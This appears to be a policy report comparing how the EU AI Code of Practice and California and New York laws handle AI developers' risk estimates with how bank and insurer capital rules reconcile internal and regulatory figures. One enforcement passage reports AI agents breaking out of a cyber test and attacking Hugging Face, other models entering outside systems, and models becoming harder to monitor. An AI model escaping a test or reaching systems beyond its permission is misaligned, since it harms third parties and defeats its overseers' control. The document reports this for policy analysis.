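Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. If it finds them unacceptable, or can foresee that they soon will be, it must act before proceeding. It can withhold the model, restrict access, or withdraw a model already on sale. It must also add safeguards as needed and then repeat the assessment.

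Measure 4.2 is the closest the Code comes to banning dangerous models, but it applies only if the developer itself finds the risk unacceptable. A company that wrongly concludes that its risk is acceptable does not breach the measure by going ahead. The Commission would have to show that the company's assessment was inadequate, for instance because the tests were below the state of the art or the margin ignored a known weakness. The quality of the estimate therefore matters more under the Code than under a fixed limit, which a regulator could enforce using its own measurement instead of the developer's.

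### Giving reasons, and saying when they would fail

Measure 7.2 requires the developer to give a detailed justification in its Model Report of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and to explain how it reached its decision. The developer must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

The invented example shows what such conditions could look like. Safeguards that failed against 1% of attackers kept the risk just inside the limit of 0.001 extra attacks a year. With 20 attempts a year and a success rate 0.4 percentage points higher with the model, the justification would fail if more than 1.25% of attackers got past the safeguards, since

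20 × 0.0125 × 0.004 = 0.001.

At a failure rate of 1%, it would also fail if attempts rose above 25 a year. If a developer writes these two figures down in advance, its monitoring staff will know what to look for, and the developer will find it harder to explain away bad news later.

Measure 7.3 requires the developer to report its risk estimates, its assumptions and uncertainties, all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The developer must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have fully drawn out the model's abilities. It must also supply at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. The requirements to provide all relevant results and random samples make it hard for a company to report only the tests that went well.

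The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. Signatories must provide it by the time the model goes on the market, but they may be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes they are acting in good faith and they file an interim report giving their reasons. The AI Office may therefore receive the full evidence three weeks after customers receive the model.

Developers must revise the report when something materially undermines the justification. This could be one of the stated conditions coming true, a change in the model's abilities, a serious incident or near miss, or a better test showing that the old one was misleading. They must also update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. CSET notes that companies need to publish summaries only when a model could pose more risk than others on the EU market, and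 then only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

### Forecasting the next tier

For every risk with tiers, Measure 1.1 also requires a developer to estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must state its assumptions. The developer may also use forecasts made jointly with other developers.

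In March 2026, a taskforce of signatories convened by the Commission discussed how to do this. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the participants considered combining companies' estimates into a regularly updated view of the whole industry. They left the methods for further work.

Unlike an estimate of catastrophic harm, a forecast of this kind can be checked within a year or two. Suppose a developer makes ten forecasts, each giving a 20% chance of reaching the next tier within six months, and reaches the tier in time in six cases. If the forecasts were sound and the outcomes independent, that would happen less than 1% of the time. The developer would have good evidence that it underestimates its own progress. It should then widen its safety margin, because the Code lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments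 among the factors a margin should reflect.

Pooling companies' forecasts can hide a short one that a supervisor needs to know about. If four companies expect to reach a tier in 24 months and a fifth expects to reach it in three months, the median forecast is still 24 months. The pooled figure would be useful alongside the individual forecasts, but a poor substitute for them.

### California and New York

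California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes the two texts as substantially identical, although some deadlines and penalties differ.

Both laws centre on catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack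 or an act that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it.

These figures describe how bad an incident must be but don't cap its probability, beyond the loose requirement that the risk be "material". A 1% annual chance of a $2 billion incident has an expected cost of $20 million a year, but it may still be a catastrophic risk under the law. So when Anterola and colleagues compared their estimate of annual cybercrime damage with California's $1 billion, they treated that figure as a limit that the legislature had not set.

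Large developers (in California, those with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and chooses safeguards, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. When these developers release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment for it. Delaney and colleagues stress that neither law sets a minimum standard for the framework.

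The state laws are more explicit than the EU Act about models that a company uses only internally. They require the company's framework to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and they require the company to report on those risks to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Delaney and colleagues explain that this matters because companies often use their most capable models for weeks or months before the public sees them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

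Deadlines for reporting incidents differ by jurisdiction. Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. Under the EU Code, the deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A developer operating in all three places will need to meet the shortest deadline that applies.

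SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management. It also forbids large developers from misleading the public about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, so a company does not break this rule if it honestly estimates a risk as low and turns out to be wrong. It very probably does break the rule if it publishes "low" while its internal estimate is eight times its own limit.

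California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue. Damage to its reputation and the cost of litigation may deter such a company more than the fine.

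Punishing companies for breaking their own promises, without setting a minimum for what they promise, also rewards vagueness. It is much easier to show that a developer broke a commitment to stop at a stated test score than a commitment that it "may consider" further safeguards. The Code reduces this problem by requiring measurable tiers and state-of-the-art methods. But a developer that breaks its own framework directly violates the law in California, while in the EU the break is evidence that it may have breached Article 55.

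### The four kinds of requirement

Most of these duties concern processes and disclosures. The thresholds are the developer's own.

| Duty | Kind of requirement | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate, mitigate and secure the model (Article 55) | Process | The Act, in general terms |
| Estimate probability and severity (Measure 3.4) | Process | The Code: state of the art |
| Define tiers and a safety margin (4.1) | Capability threshold | The developer, with reasons |
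| Proceed only if the risk is acceptable (4.2) | Process that applies the threshold | The developer |
| Forecast the next tier (1.1) | Process and disclosure | The Code |
| Give reasons and evidence in the Model Report (7.2, 7.3) | Disclosure | The Code |
| Publish a framework (SB 53, RAISE Act) | Disclosure | The law for topics, the developer for content |
| Follow that framework (SB 53, RAISE Act) | Usually capability thresholds and processes | The developer |
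| Report incidents and internal-use risks (SB 53, RAISE Act) | Disclosure | The law |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk (SB 53, RAISE Act) | Disclosure | The law |

No row contains a numerical risk limit. A developer could set one for itself by writing a probability and a severity into a tier, and would then have to keep to that limit. Few companies are likely to do this while their competitors use softer wording.

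### Enforcement in the EU

The Article 55 duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request documents and information under Article 91 of the Act and evaluate a model itself under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can require safeguards or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as the preferred first step, with formal powers for cases in which discussions are not enough.

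The Commission first used the powers in August, almost certainly on the 24th. Mätzler, writing as a representative of model providers, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives 29 August, a Saturday, which matches the announcement. According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, and the Commission confirmed them on 1 September.

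Mondaq separates the requests into two sets. The first, about copyright and transparency, went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data or joined the informal discussions. The second, about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Mätzler describes the Article 55 questions as an addition to the first requests, so both sets probably went out on 24 August.

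A series of accidents led to a second round. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a cyber test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies, though at that stage the Commission was only requesting information, a step short of a formal investigation.

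Whether the Act covers these incidents is unclear. Article 55 applies to models on the market, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack chiefly to a research model it had never released. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some lawyers disagree. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, which covers a developer's own use of its models, so they may have committed to more than the Act can require.

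On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a spokesperson as saying that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

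The question about risk assessment tests whether the companies revised their estimates after events they had failed to prevent. The answers will be hard to verify because the Commission gets most of its facts from the same companies. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups and several researchers and members of the European Parliament urge the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims independently. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which one of those groups, Pour Demain, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

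Virkkunen said in November that the Commission could still open investigations. By 24 November the Commission had announced no formal proceedings, model evaluation or fine under these rules, and no developer had been required to defend its tiers or safety margin in a public case.

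## Why a bank's own capital figure differs from the regulatory one

Banks have had to explain their own risk figures to supervisors for about two decades. The formula behind the regulatory requirement is public, so a bank can change one assumption at a time and see how much each one contributes to the gap between its own capital figure and the regulatory one.

### Expected and unexpected loss

A loan's expected loss is the average amount the bank expects to lose on it in a year. It is the product of three numbers: the probability that the borrower defaults within a year (PD), the share of the debt the bank would then lose (loss given default, or LGD), and the amount owed at default. With a PD of 1% and an LGD of 45%, the expected loss is 0.45% of the amount owed.

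Banks hold capital to cover unexpected losses, meaning losses above the average. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes the international standard for bank capital. *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains how the Committee sets the capital requirement for these losses.

Holding enough capital to survive the loss of every loan at once would be wasteful, so supervisors must decide how often they will accept a bank failing. The committee chose a confidence level of 99.9%, which means losses should exceed a bank's capital once in a thousand years on average. It set the level this high partly because banks' estimates may be wrong, and partly because some of what counts as capital absorbs losses less well than the rest. The 99.9% level therefore includes a safety margin, but the committee does not say how large it is.

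### The formula for a corporate loan

Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank with its supervisor's permission puts its own risk estimates into a formula that the committee wrote. For a loan to a large company, the required capital K, as a share of the amount owed, is

K = [LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) ÷ (1 − 1.5 × b).

| Term | Meaning | Where it comes from |
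|---|---|---|
| PD | Probability of default within a year, in average conditions | The bank |
| LGD | Share of the debt lost in a default, in a downturn | The bank or the rules |
| M | Maturity of the loan in years | The loan's terms, or a fixed 2.5 |
| R | Correlation: how closely the borrower's fortunes follow the economy | The rules, which derive it from the PD |
| 0.999 | Confidence level | The rules |
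| b | Strength of the adjustment for maturity | The rules, which derive it from the PD |
| N | Converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, using the normal distribution | Mathematics |
| G | Does the reverse of N | Mathematics |

The rules calculate R and b as follows, where ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718:

R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), with w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) ÷ (1 − e^(−50))

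b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln(PD))²

The formula is based on a model in which a company defaults if the value of its assets falls below what it owes. The committee assumes changes in this value are normally distributed. A PD of 1% then means the company defaults if the change is more than 2.33 standard deviations below average, so G(PD) is −2.33.

Each company's fortunes depend partly on the economy, which affects all borrowers, and partly on factors specific to the company. R determines how much the economy matters. In a portfolio of many small loans, the company-specific factors cancel out, so only the economy can cause a disastrous year. The formula therefore sets the economy at its worst level in a thousand years, 3.09 standard deviations below average, and calculates the share of borrowers that would default.

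For a PD of 1%, an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years, the calculation has five steps:

1. The weight w is 0.393, which makes the correlation R 0.193.
2. In the thousand-year downturn, the default threshold moves from −2.33 to (−2.33 + 0.439 × 3.09) ÷ 0.898 = −1.08.
3. N(−1.08) is 14.0%, so the default rate rises from 1% to 14%.
4. The bank loses 45% of those loans, or 6.31% of the total. Subtracting the expected loss of 0.45% leaves 5.86%.
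5. The factor b is 0.137, so the maturity adjustment is 1 ÷ (1 − 1.5 × 0.137) = 1.26. It raises the capital to 7.39% of the loan.

The maturity adjustment accounts for the chance that a borrower's credit rating falls without a default, which is more likely over a longer loan. For a one-year loan, the adjustment is exactly 1.

The bank multiplies K by 12.5, the inverse of the 8% minimum capital ratio, to get a risk weight of 92.3%. This is in line with the 92.32% in the published table, *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019). A €1 million loan counts as about €923,000 of risk-weighted assets and requires about €73,900 of capital.

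### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table repeats the calculation up to step 4, before the maturity adjustment, with one input changed in each row.

| Change | Capital as a share of the loan |
|---|---|
| None | 5.86% |
| Confidence level of 99.97%, not 99.9% | 7.69% |
| Correlation of 0.12, not 0.193 | 3.61% |
| LGD of 40%, not 45% | 5.21% |
| PD of 0.5%, not 1% (R rises to 0.213) | 4.17% |

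The highest figure is more than twice the lowest, although every row applies the same formula correctly. A bank and its supervisor can therefore get very different figures even if neither miscalculates.

The reasons for disagreement differ from row to row. A confidence level is a choice about how much risk to accept, so data on borrowers cannot show that 99.97% is right and 99.9% wrong. A bank might choose the higher level to reassure its lenders. The PD and LGD are factual estimates, and the bank can compare them with what its borrowers later do. Correlation is also a matter of fact, but it is much harder to observe because it is visible mainly when many companies default together.

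The committee estimated the correlations for companies from default records that supervisors in the G10 group of large economies had collected. It concluded that larger companies depend more on the state of the economy, though it conceded that the evidence was not completely conclusive. The rules therefore set a lower correlation for smaller firms. With the same PD and LGD, a loan to a company with a turnover of €5 million has a risk weight of 72.40%, compared with 92.32% for a larger company.

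Correlation is also partly a policy decision. The Basel Committee's current framework, *IRB approach*, multiplies the correlation by 1.25 for loans to unregulated financial institutions and large regulated ones. In the example, this would raise R to 0.241 and the capital before the maturity adjustment to 7.49%. A bank would have to use the multiplier even if its own data showed no higher correlation for these loans.

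For loans to households, the committee derived the correlations partly from the banks' own models. It worked out which correlations would make its formula roughly reproduce the economic capital figures of large international banks, and acknowledged that the result would not match every bank. If a bank's internal figure for household loans is close to the regulatory one, the agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the regulatory figure is partly based on models like the bank's own.

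Banks' advantage over AI developers is also smaller than it first appears. Banks have good records of ordinary defaults, but nobody has a thousand years of comparable lending history, so they have to use a model to estimate the most important number in the calculation, the default rate in an extremely bad year.

### Inputs that the rules override

Sometimes a bank's estimate differs from the regulatory figure because the rules don't accept the bank's own input. The Basel Committee sets a minimum probability of default (PD) of 0.05% for all borrowers except governments. If a bank estimates a very safe company's PD at 0.03%, the published table gives a risk weight of 14.44%, but the bank must use the 19.65% weight for a PD of 0.05%. The floor raises the capital requirement for that loan by 36%. In other cases, the Basel Committee allows supervisors to replace the bank's estimate entirely with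 a value they set.

The LGD must also reflect a downturn, when the bank would recover less by selling the borrower's property. A bank that prices its loans using an average LGD of 40% may therefore have to use 45% to calculate the capital requirement. Capital in the formula is proportional to LGD, so this alone makes the requirement an eighth higher than the internal figure.

### Different periods and different risks

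The choice of period can change the apparent size of a loss. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, describes in its guide to internal capital assessments (ECB, 2026) a bank that would lose €100 million of economic value if interest rates rose by two percentage points. In the bank's accounts, the same rise might cut profits by €15 million, €13 million and €10 million over the next three years. The economic figure includes the full €100 million immediately, while a three-year projection of the accounts includes only €38 million.

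The minimum requirement covers credit risk, market risk in trading, and operational risk such as fraud or computer failure. A bank's internal assessment should also cover risks that the minimum leaves out, such as interest-rate risk on ordinary loans and deposits. A bank that funds long-term fixed-rate loans with short-term deposits can lose a great deal when rates rise, even if every borrower repays.

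The formula also leaves out concentration. The committee wanted the capital for each loan to depend only on that loan, because accounting for the whole portfolio would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. With the figures above, the formula therefore requires €73.9 million both for a thousand loans of €1 million to different companies and for a single loan of €1 billion with the same PD, LGD and maturity. But the single borrower has a 1% chance of defaulting, and the bank would then lose €450 million. The chance that losses on the single loan exceed the capital is therefore 1 in 100 instead of the intended 1 in 1,000.

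The committee calibrated the formula to well-diversified banks and left it to other banks and their supervisors to correct for concentration. For this reason, OSFI's *Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process (ICAAP) for Deposit-Taking Institutions* (2010), a guideline from Canada's banking supervisor, warns banks not to rely only on the minimum. A bank that depends on a few large borrowers should expect its own figure to exceed the formula's, and a supervisor might reasonably be suspicious if it does not.

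### Adding up the risks

Banks that measure several risks have to combine them, and different risks rarely produce their worst losses in the same year. One common method of combining two capital amounts, A and B, is

total = √(A² + B² + 2 × ρ × A × B),

where ρ is the correlation between the two risks. Suppose that a bank needs €60 million for credit risk and €40 million for interest-rate risk, and that the correlation is 0.25. The total is €80 million, which is €20 million less than the sum. If the correlation were 1, the total would be the full €100 million.

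The ECB tells banks to be careful about lowering their capital figure to reflect diversification between types of risk, since correlations estimated in normal times may not hold in a crisis. EU supervisors do not count this diversification when they review a bank's capital, and a bank that does count it must also report its figures before diversification. Even adding up the separate risk estimates may not be cautious enough, because one risk can make another worse. For example, if higher interest rates cause borrowers to default, the combined loss could exceed the sum of the two losses estimated separately.

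### What counts as capital

The internal and regulatory calculations can produce different figures for how much capital a bank has, as well as for how much it needs.

Regulatory capital includes some debts that absorb losses only if the bank fails. The ECB expects a bank to leave these out of its internal capital, because the internal assessment is meant to keep the bank running. The bank should also deduct losses that its accounts do not yet show. In one of the ECB's examples, a bank's government bonds are worth €100 million less than its accounts show. The bank deducts the full €100 million from its internal capital, but might expect accounting losses of only €10 million in the first year and €20 million in the second.

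US banking agencies supplemented a December 2007 capital rule with guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Review Process of Capital Adequacy (Pillar 2)*. Under this guidance, a bank whose definition of capital differs from the regulatory one should reconcile the two and justify including anything the regulatory definition excludes.

### The bank's own assessment

The Basel standard has three parts, or pillars. Pillar 1 is the minimum requirement, Pillar 2 is the supervisor's review of each bank, and Pillar 3 is public disclosure. Under Pillar 2, a bank must assess for itself how much capital it needs, which is called the internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP).

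An ICAAP is broader than an economic capital model. OSFI says banks designed these models to compare the risks of different businesses and to set prices, usually under normal conditions. The models can contribute to the assessment but cannot replace it, because a bank must also consider severe conditions and risks that are hard to quantify, such as damage to its reputation.

The ECB expects banks to look at their capital from two perspectives. In the economic perspective, the bank measures all the material risks to its economic value, usually over one year, and compares them with its internal capital. In the normative perspective, it projects whether it will meet its regulatory requirements over at least three years, under both expected and severe conditions. Each perspective should inform the other, since a loss already visible in economic terms may reach the accounts later, and a severe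 scenario may reveal a risk that the economic model has missed.

The ECB's current guide, dated July 2026, is a limited revision of its 2018 guide. In its announcement of the changes, the ECB (2026) said it would clarify the status of the management buffer, the extra capital a bank chooses to hold above its supervisory requirements. The ECB also stressed that its guides are not legally binding, although EU law does require banks to carry out the assessment itself.

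A bank could satisfy all this with an assessment that nobody in the bank uses, so the ECB asks for evidence that the results affect decisions such as pay, loan prices and dividends. The bank's management body must also sign a yearly statement on whether its capital is adequate. If a bank sets its loan prices with one estimate and shows its supervisor a more reassuring one, these checks should reveal the inconsistency.

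### Accounting for the gap

The ECB (2026) asks banks to submit a separate document by 15 March each year that reconciles their internal figures with the Pillar 1 requirement. Banks should put a number on each difference as far as possible. The ECB suggests that they start with differences in scope, such as risks or subsidiaries that only one calculation includes. For each remaining risk, they would then start from the internal figure and change one assumption at a time until they reach the regulatory figure.

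A hypothetical bank has €10 billion of loans like the one in the worked example. For credit risk, it uses a 99.97% confidence level, a correlation of 0.12 and no maturity adjustment, which gives €462 million. It adds €200 million for interest-rate risk, with no allowance for diversification.

| Step | € million |
|---|---|
| Internal figure | 662 |
| Remove interest-rate risk, which Pillar 1 does not cover | −200 |
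| Lower the confidence level from 99.97% to 99.9% | −100 |
| Raise the correlation from 0.12 to 0.193 | +225 |
| Add the maturity adjustment | +152 |
| Pillar 1 requirement for these loans | 739 |

The bank's and the regulator's totals differ by only €77 million, but their figures for credit risk on the loans differ by €277 million. The bank's €200 million for interest-rate risk offsets most of that gap. If the bank had needed €277 million for interest-rate risk, the totals would have matched, and comparing them alone would not have revealed the disagreement about the loans.

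The size of each step also depends on the order. If the bank changed the correlation first, that step would add €307 million instead of €225 million, and lowering the confidence level would then subtract €182 million instead of €100 million, because a change in correlation has a larger effect at a higher confidence level. A bank that wanted to play down a controversial assumption could choose the order that made its effect look smallest, so it would be better to fix the order in advance and keep it from year to year.

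The ECB expects the same document to reconcile the two measures of available capital. Suppose the invented bank has €1,000 million of regulatory capital, including €150 million of debt that absorbs losses only if the bank fails. It also has €100 million of hidden losses on bonds. Subtracting both amounts leaves €750 million of internal capital. Although the bank estimates that it needs less capital than the Pillar 1 calculation requires, its surplus is only €88 million by its own measures, compared with €261 million under Pillar 1.

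When banks fill in the ECB's template for these figures, they must use the numbers they produced for internal purposes, without altering them to fit. Altered figures would hide how the bank sees its risks.

### When the internal figure is lower

A low internal estimate does not reduce the regulatory minimum. The US guidance calls the minimum a floor that applies "even if bank management believes that there is justification to maintain less capital". In the example, the bank must hold at least €739 million in capital against its loans, however low its own model's estimate is.

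The Pillar 1 requirement sets a minimum for the capital a bank holds, but the ECB states that banks need not treat it as a floor for their internal risk figures. The ECB generally expects the assumptions behind those figures to be at least as cautious overall as those in the Pillar 1 models, though a bank can use a confidence level below 99.9% if its other assumptions make up for it. A bank can therefore report that it thinks a risk is smaller than the rules imply and still comply. The ECB wants banks to use both perspectives because, in its view, neither figure is always the stricter one.

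If a bank's own capital figure is higher than the regulatory minimum, the minimum does not justify holding less. The US guidance says a bank's capital should exceed the minimum and be adequate by the bank's own assessment. The board or its delegate should review at least once a year how the internal measures compare with the regulatory, accounting and market ones.

### Supervisory add-ons

Supervisors can also require more capital than either the formula or the bank's own figure. In the EU, this addition is the Pillar 2 requirement, which is binding and specific to each bank. The supervisor sets it risk by risk, using the bank's internal assessment as one source of information. Capital buffers sit above this requirement. A bank may use them in bad times, but it then faces limits on dividends and bonuses. Pillar 2 guidance is the further amount the supervisor considers appropriate on top of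 the buffers. A bank that falls below the guidance must tell the supervisor and prepare a new capital plan.

With these additions, requirements and guidance for 2026 average 15.6% of risk-weighted assets at the banks the ECB supervises, almost twice the 8% minimum. The Pillar 2 requirement accounts for about 2.1 percentage points of that. The invented bank has about €9.2 billion of risk-weighted assets, so it would need €1,440 million at the average rate. Its €1,000 million is enough for the minimum and for its own assessment, but €440 million less than it would need at that rate.

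US supervisors can likewise require a bank to hold more capital, improve its controls, or reduce its risks. Extra capital is not always the best remedy. If a bank has lent too much to one company, selling part of the loan removes the cause, while more capital only makes a loss easier to survive.

An add-on is harder for a bank to reconcile than the formula because it depends partly on judgement. OSFI says it does not want its reviews to become a mechanical process of adding amounts. It considers how cautious the bank's estimates are, which risks the minimum covers badly or not at all, and outside factors such as the economic cycle. Judgement lets a supervisor respond to problems that no formula covers, but it also prevents the bank from reproducing the result. The bank can at most ask which risk each part of the add-on covers and compare that part with its own estimate.

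### The insurers' duty to assess their differences

Insurers in the EU have a more direct duty to examine the gap. Solvency II, the directive that governs them, sets a capital requirement meant to cover a year's losses with 99.5% probability. Most insurers calculate it with a standard formula, and some use an approved model of their own. Article 45 requires every insurer to carry out an "own risk and solvency assessment", which must include how significantly its risk profile deviates from the assumptions underlying the capital requirement.

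The standard formula might assume that homes have an average exposure to flooding, while an insurer covers mostly houses beside one river. The insurer must examine whether that assumption suits its business and how much the difference matters, as well as reporting that it has the capital required under the formula.

The law requires an insurer to compare its own capital figure with the regulatory one, whereas the ECB's step-by-step reconciliation for banks comes from non-binding guidance. The insurer must also start from the assumptions behind the two figures rather than the totals, so it has to look for differences even when the totals agree. An AI developer has no equivalent starting point, because regulators have not published a standard calculation of a model's risk.

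Under Article 45, an insurer's own risk assessment is not used to calculate its required capital, so an insurer that finds it is safer than the formula assumes gets no automatic reduction. An insurer that finds it is riskier may face an add-on, which Article 37 allows in exceptional circumstances when the deviation is significant. Insurers therefore have a reason to conclude that any difference is insignificant, and a supervisor has to check that conclusion as carefully as an admission that the formula does not fit.

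## When regulators let a firm's own model set its requirement

Letting a bank's own risk model help set its capital requirement gives the bank a reason to understate its risk. Regulators accepted this conflict of interest in exchange for control over the model. They examine the model before the bank may use it, then monitor its results. If it performs badly, they raise the bank's requirement or withdraw permission to use the model. In March 2026, US regulators proposed abandoning most of this thirty-year-old arrangement.

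### The terms of the bargain

The Basel Committee let banks use their own models to set capital requirements for trading losses in 1996 and for loans in 2004. Before 2004, the rules sorted loans into a few broad groups, so a loan to a strong company needed as much capital as a loan to a weak one.

To win approval under the 2004 framework, a bank had to have graded its borrowers in broadly the required way for at least three years and have at least five years of data to estimate default rates. It also had to use the same grades when it approved loans and managed its risks. This condition, known as the use test, was meant to discourage banks from understating risk, because a bank that relied on flattering estimates in its own business would charge its borrowers too little.

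After approval, the bank needs permission for any major change to the model. A supervisor that finds a weakness can demand extra capital, replace one of the bank's inputs with a more cautious value, or send the bank back to the standard calculation. The last sanction is awkward to use because a bank whose model has just failed has often lost money as well, so the higher requirement would take effect when the bank is least able to raise funds.

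### Backtesting a trading model

Trading models are the easiest to check because they make a new prediction every day. The bank estimates its 99% value at risk, which is the loss it should exceed on only 1% of days. If the estimate is €10 million and the bank loses €12 million, that day counts as an exception. An accurate model should produce an average of 2.5 exceptions over 250 trading days, or about a year.

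The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of Backtesting* (1996) sorts backtesting results into three zones by number of exceptions. In the green zone, the supervisor takes no action. In the yellow zone, it normally raises the bank's requirement unless the bank can show that something other than a bad model was the cause. In the red zone, it presumes that the model is at fault, raises the requirement automatically and may withdraw approval.

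The requirement is usually a multiple of the bank's recent average value at risk. Under the 1996 multipliers, a bank with an average of €20 million would need €60 million in the green zone and €80 million in the red zone. The latest Basel standard uses a different risk measure and lower multipliers, but keeps the zones.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier, 1996 | Multiplier, latest standard | Chance with an accurate model |
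|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | 89.2% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 | 6.7% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 | 2.7% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 | 1.0% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 | 0.3% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.03% |

The increases in the multiplier roughly offset the error implied by the exceptions. Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%, so the bank's figure looks like a 98% estimate instead of a 99% one. In a normal distribution, the 98% level is 2.05 standard deviations from the average and the 99% level is 2.33. Multiplying 3 by 2.33 ÷ 2.05 gives about 3.4, the multiplier for five exceptions. The penalty therefore does little to deter a bank from understating its risk, because the bank holds too little capital until the exceptions accumulate and only then has to hold about the right amount.

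### How often the test is wrong

If each day has a probability p of an exception and the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For an accurate model, p is 0.01. Adding up the results for zero to four exceptions gives 89.2%, so an accurate model still lands in the yellow or red zone in about 11% of years.

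The next table adds two faulty models. Losses exceed one model's estimate on 2% of days and the other's on 3%, so their true coverage is 98% and 97%.

| True coverage | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

A model with 98% coverage, which has twice the proper rate of exceptions, has a 44% chance of passing. Starting the yellow zone at seven exceptions instead of five would let nearly all accurate models pass, but it would also raise the 98% model's chance to 76%. More data would help, since with 1,000 trading days and a limit of 14 exceptions, about 8% of accurate models would fail and about 10% of the 98% models would pass. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and by then the bank may hold quite different positions.

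The red zone is much more reliable, because an accurate model would enter it only about once in 4,000 years if days were independent. But exceptions cluster in crises, so several banks can enter the red zone together even if their models were reasonable in calmer markets.

The test also does not account for the size of the losses. A bank whose losses exceed a €10 million estimate on four days is in the green zone whether they exceed it by €1 million or €500 million each time. This is one reason the latest standard bases capital on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, although it still counts exceptions against value at risk.

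A bank's risk estimates are harder to test for loans than for trades. Suppose a bank lends to 500 large companies and estimates that each has a 0.2% chance of defaulting in a year, so it expects one default. If the true chance is 0.4%, it should expect two. But it would still have a 41% chance of seeing no more than one default in any given year, and it has to wait another year for its next result. Defaults also cluster in recessions, which makes a single year even less informative. AI developers' estimates of catastrophic risk are even harder to test, because there are no past catastrophes to count.

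### Different answers for the same exposures

Supervisors can learn something about banks' models without waiting for losses by giving several banks the same portfolio and comparing their results. The Basel Committee published two such exercises in 2013.

For *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for market risk*, 15 large banks ran their models on hypothetical trading portfolios. For one diversified portfolio, the banks' capital requirements ranged from about €13 million to about €34 million. Some of the spread arose because supervisors had set different multipliers for different banks.

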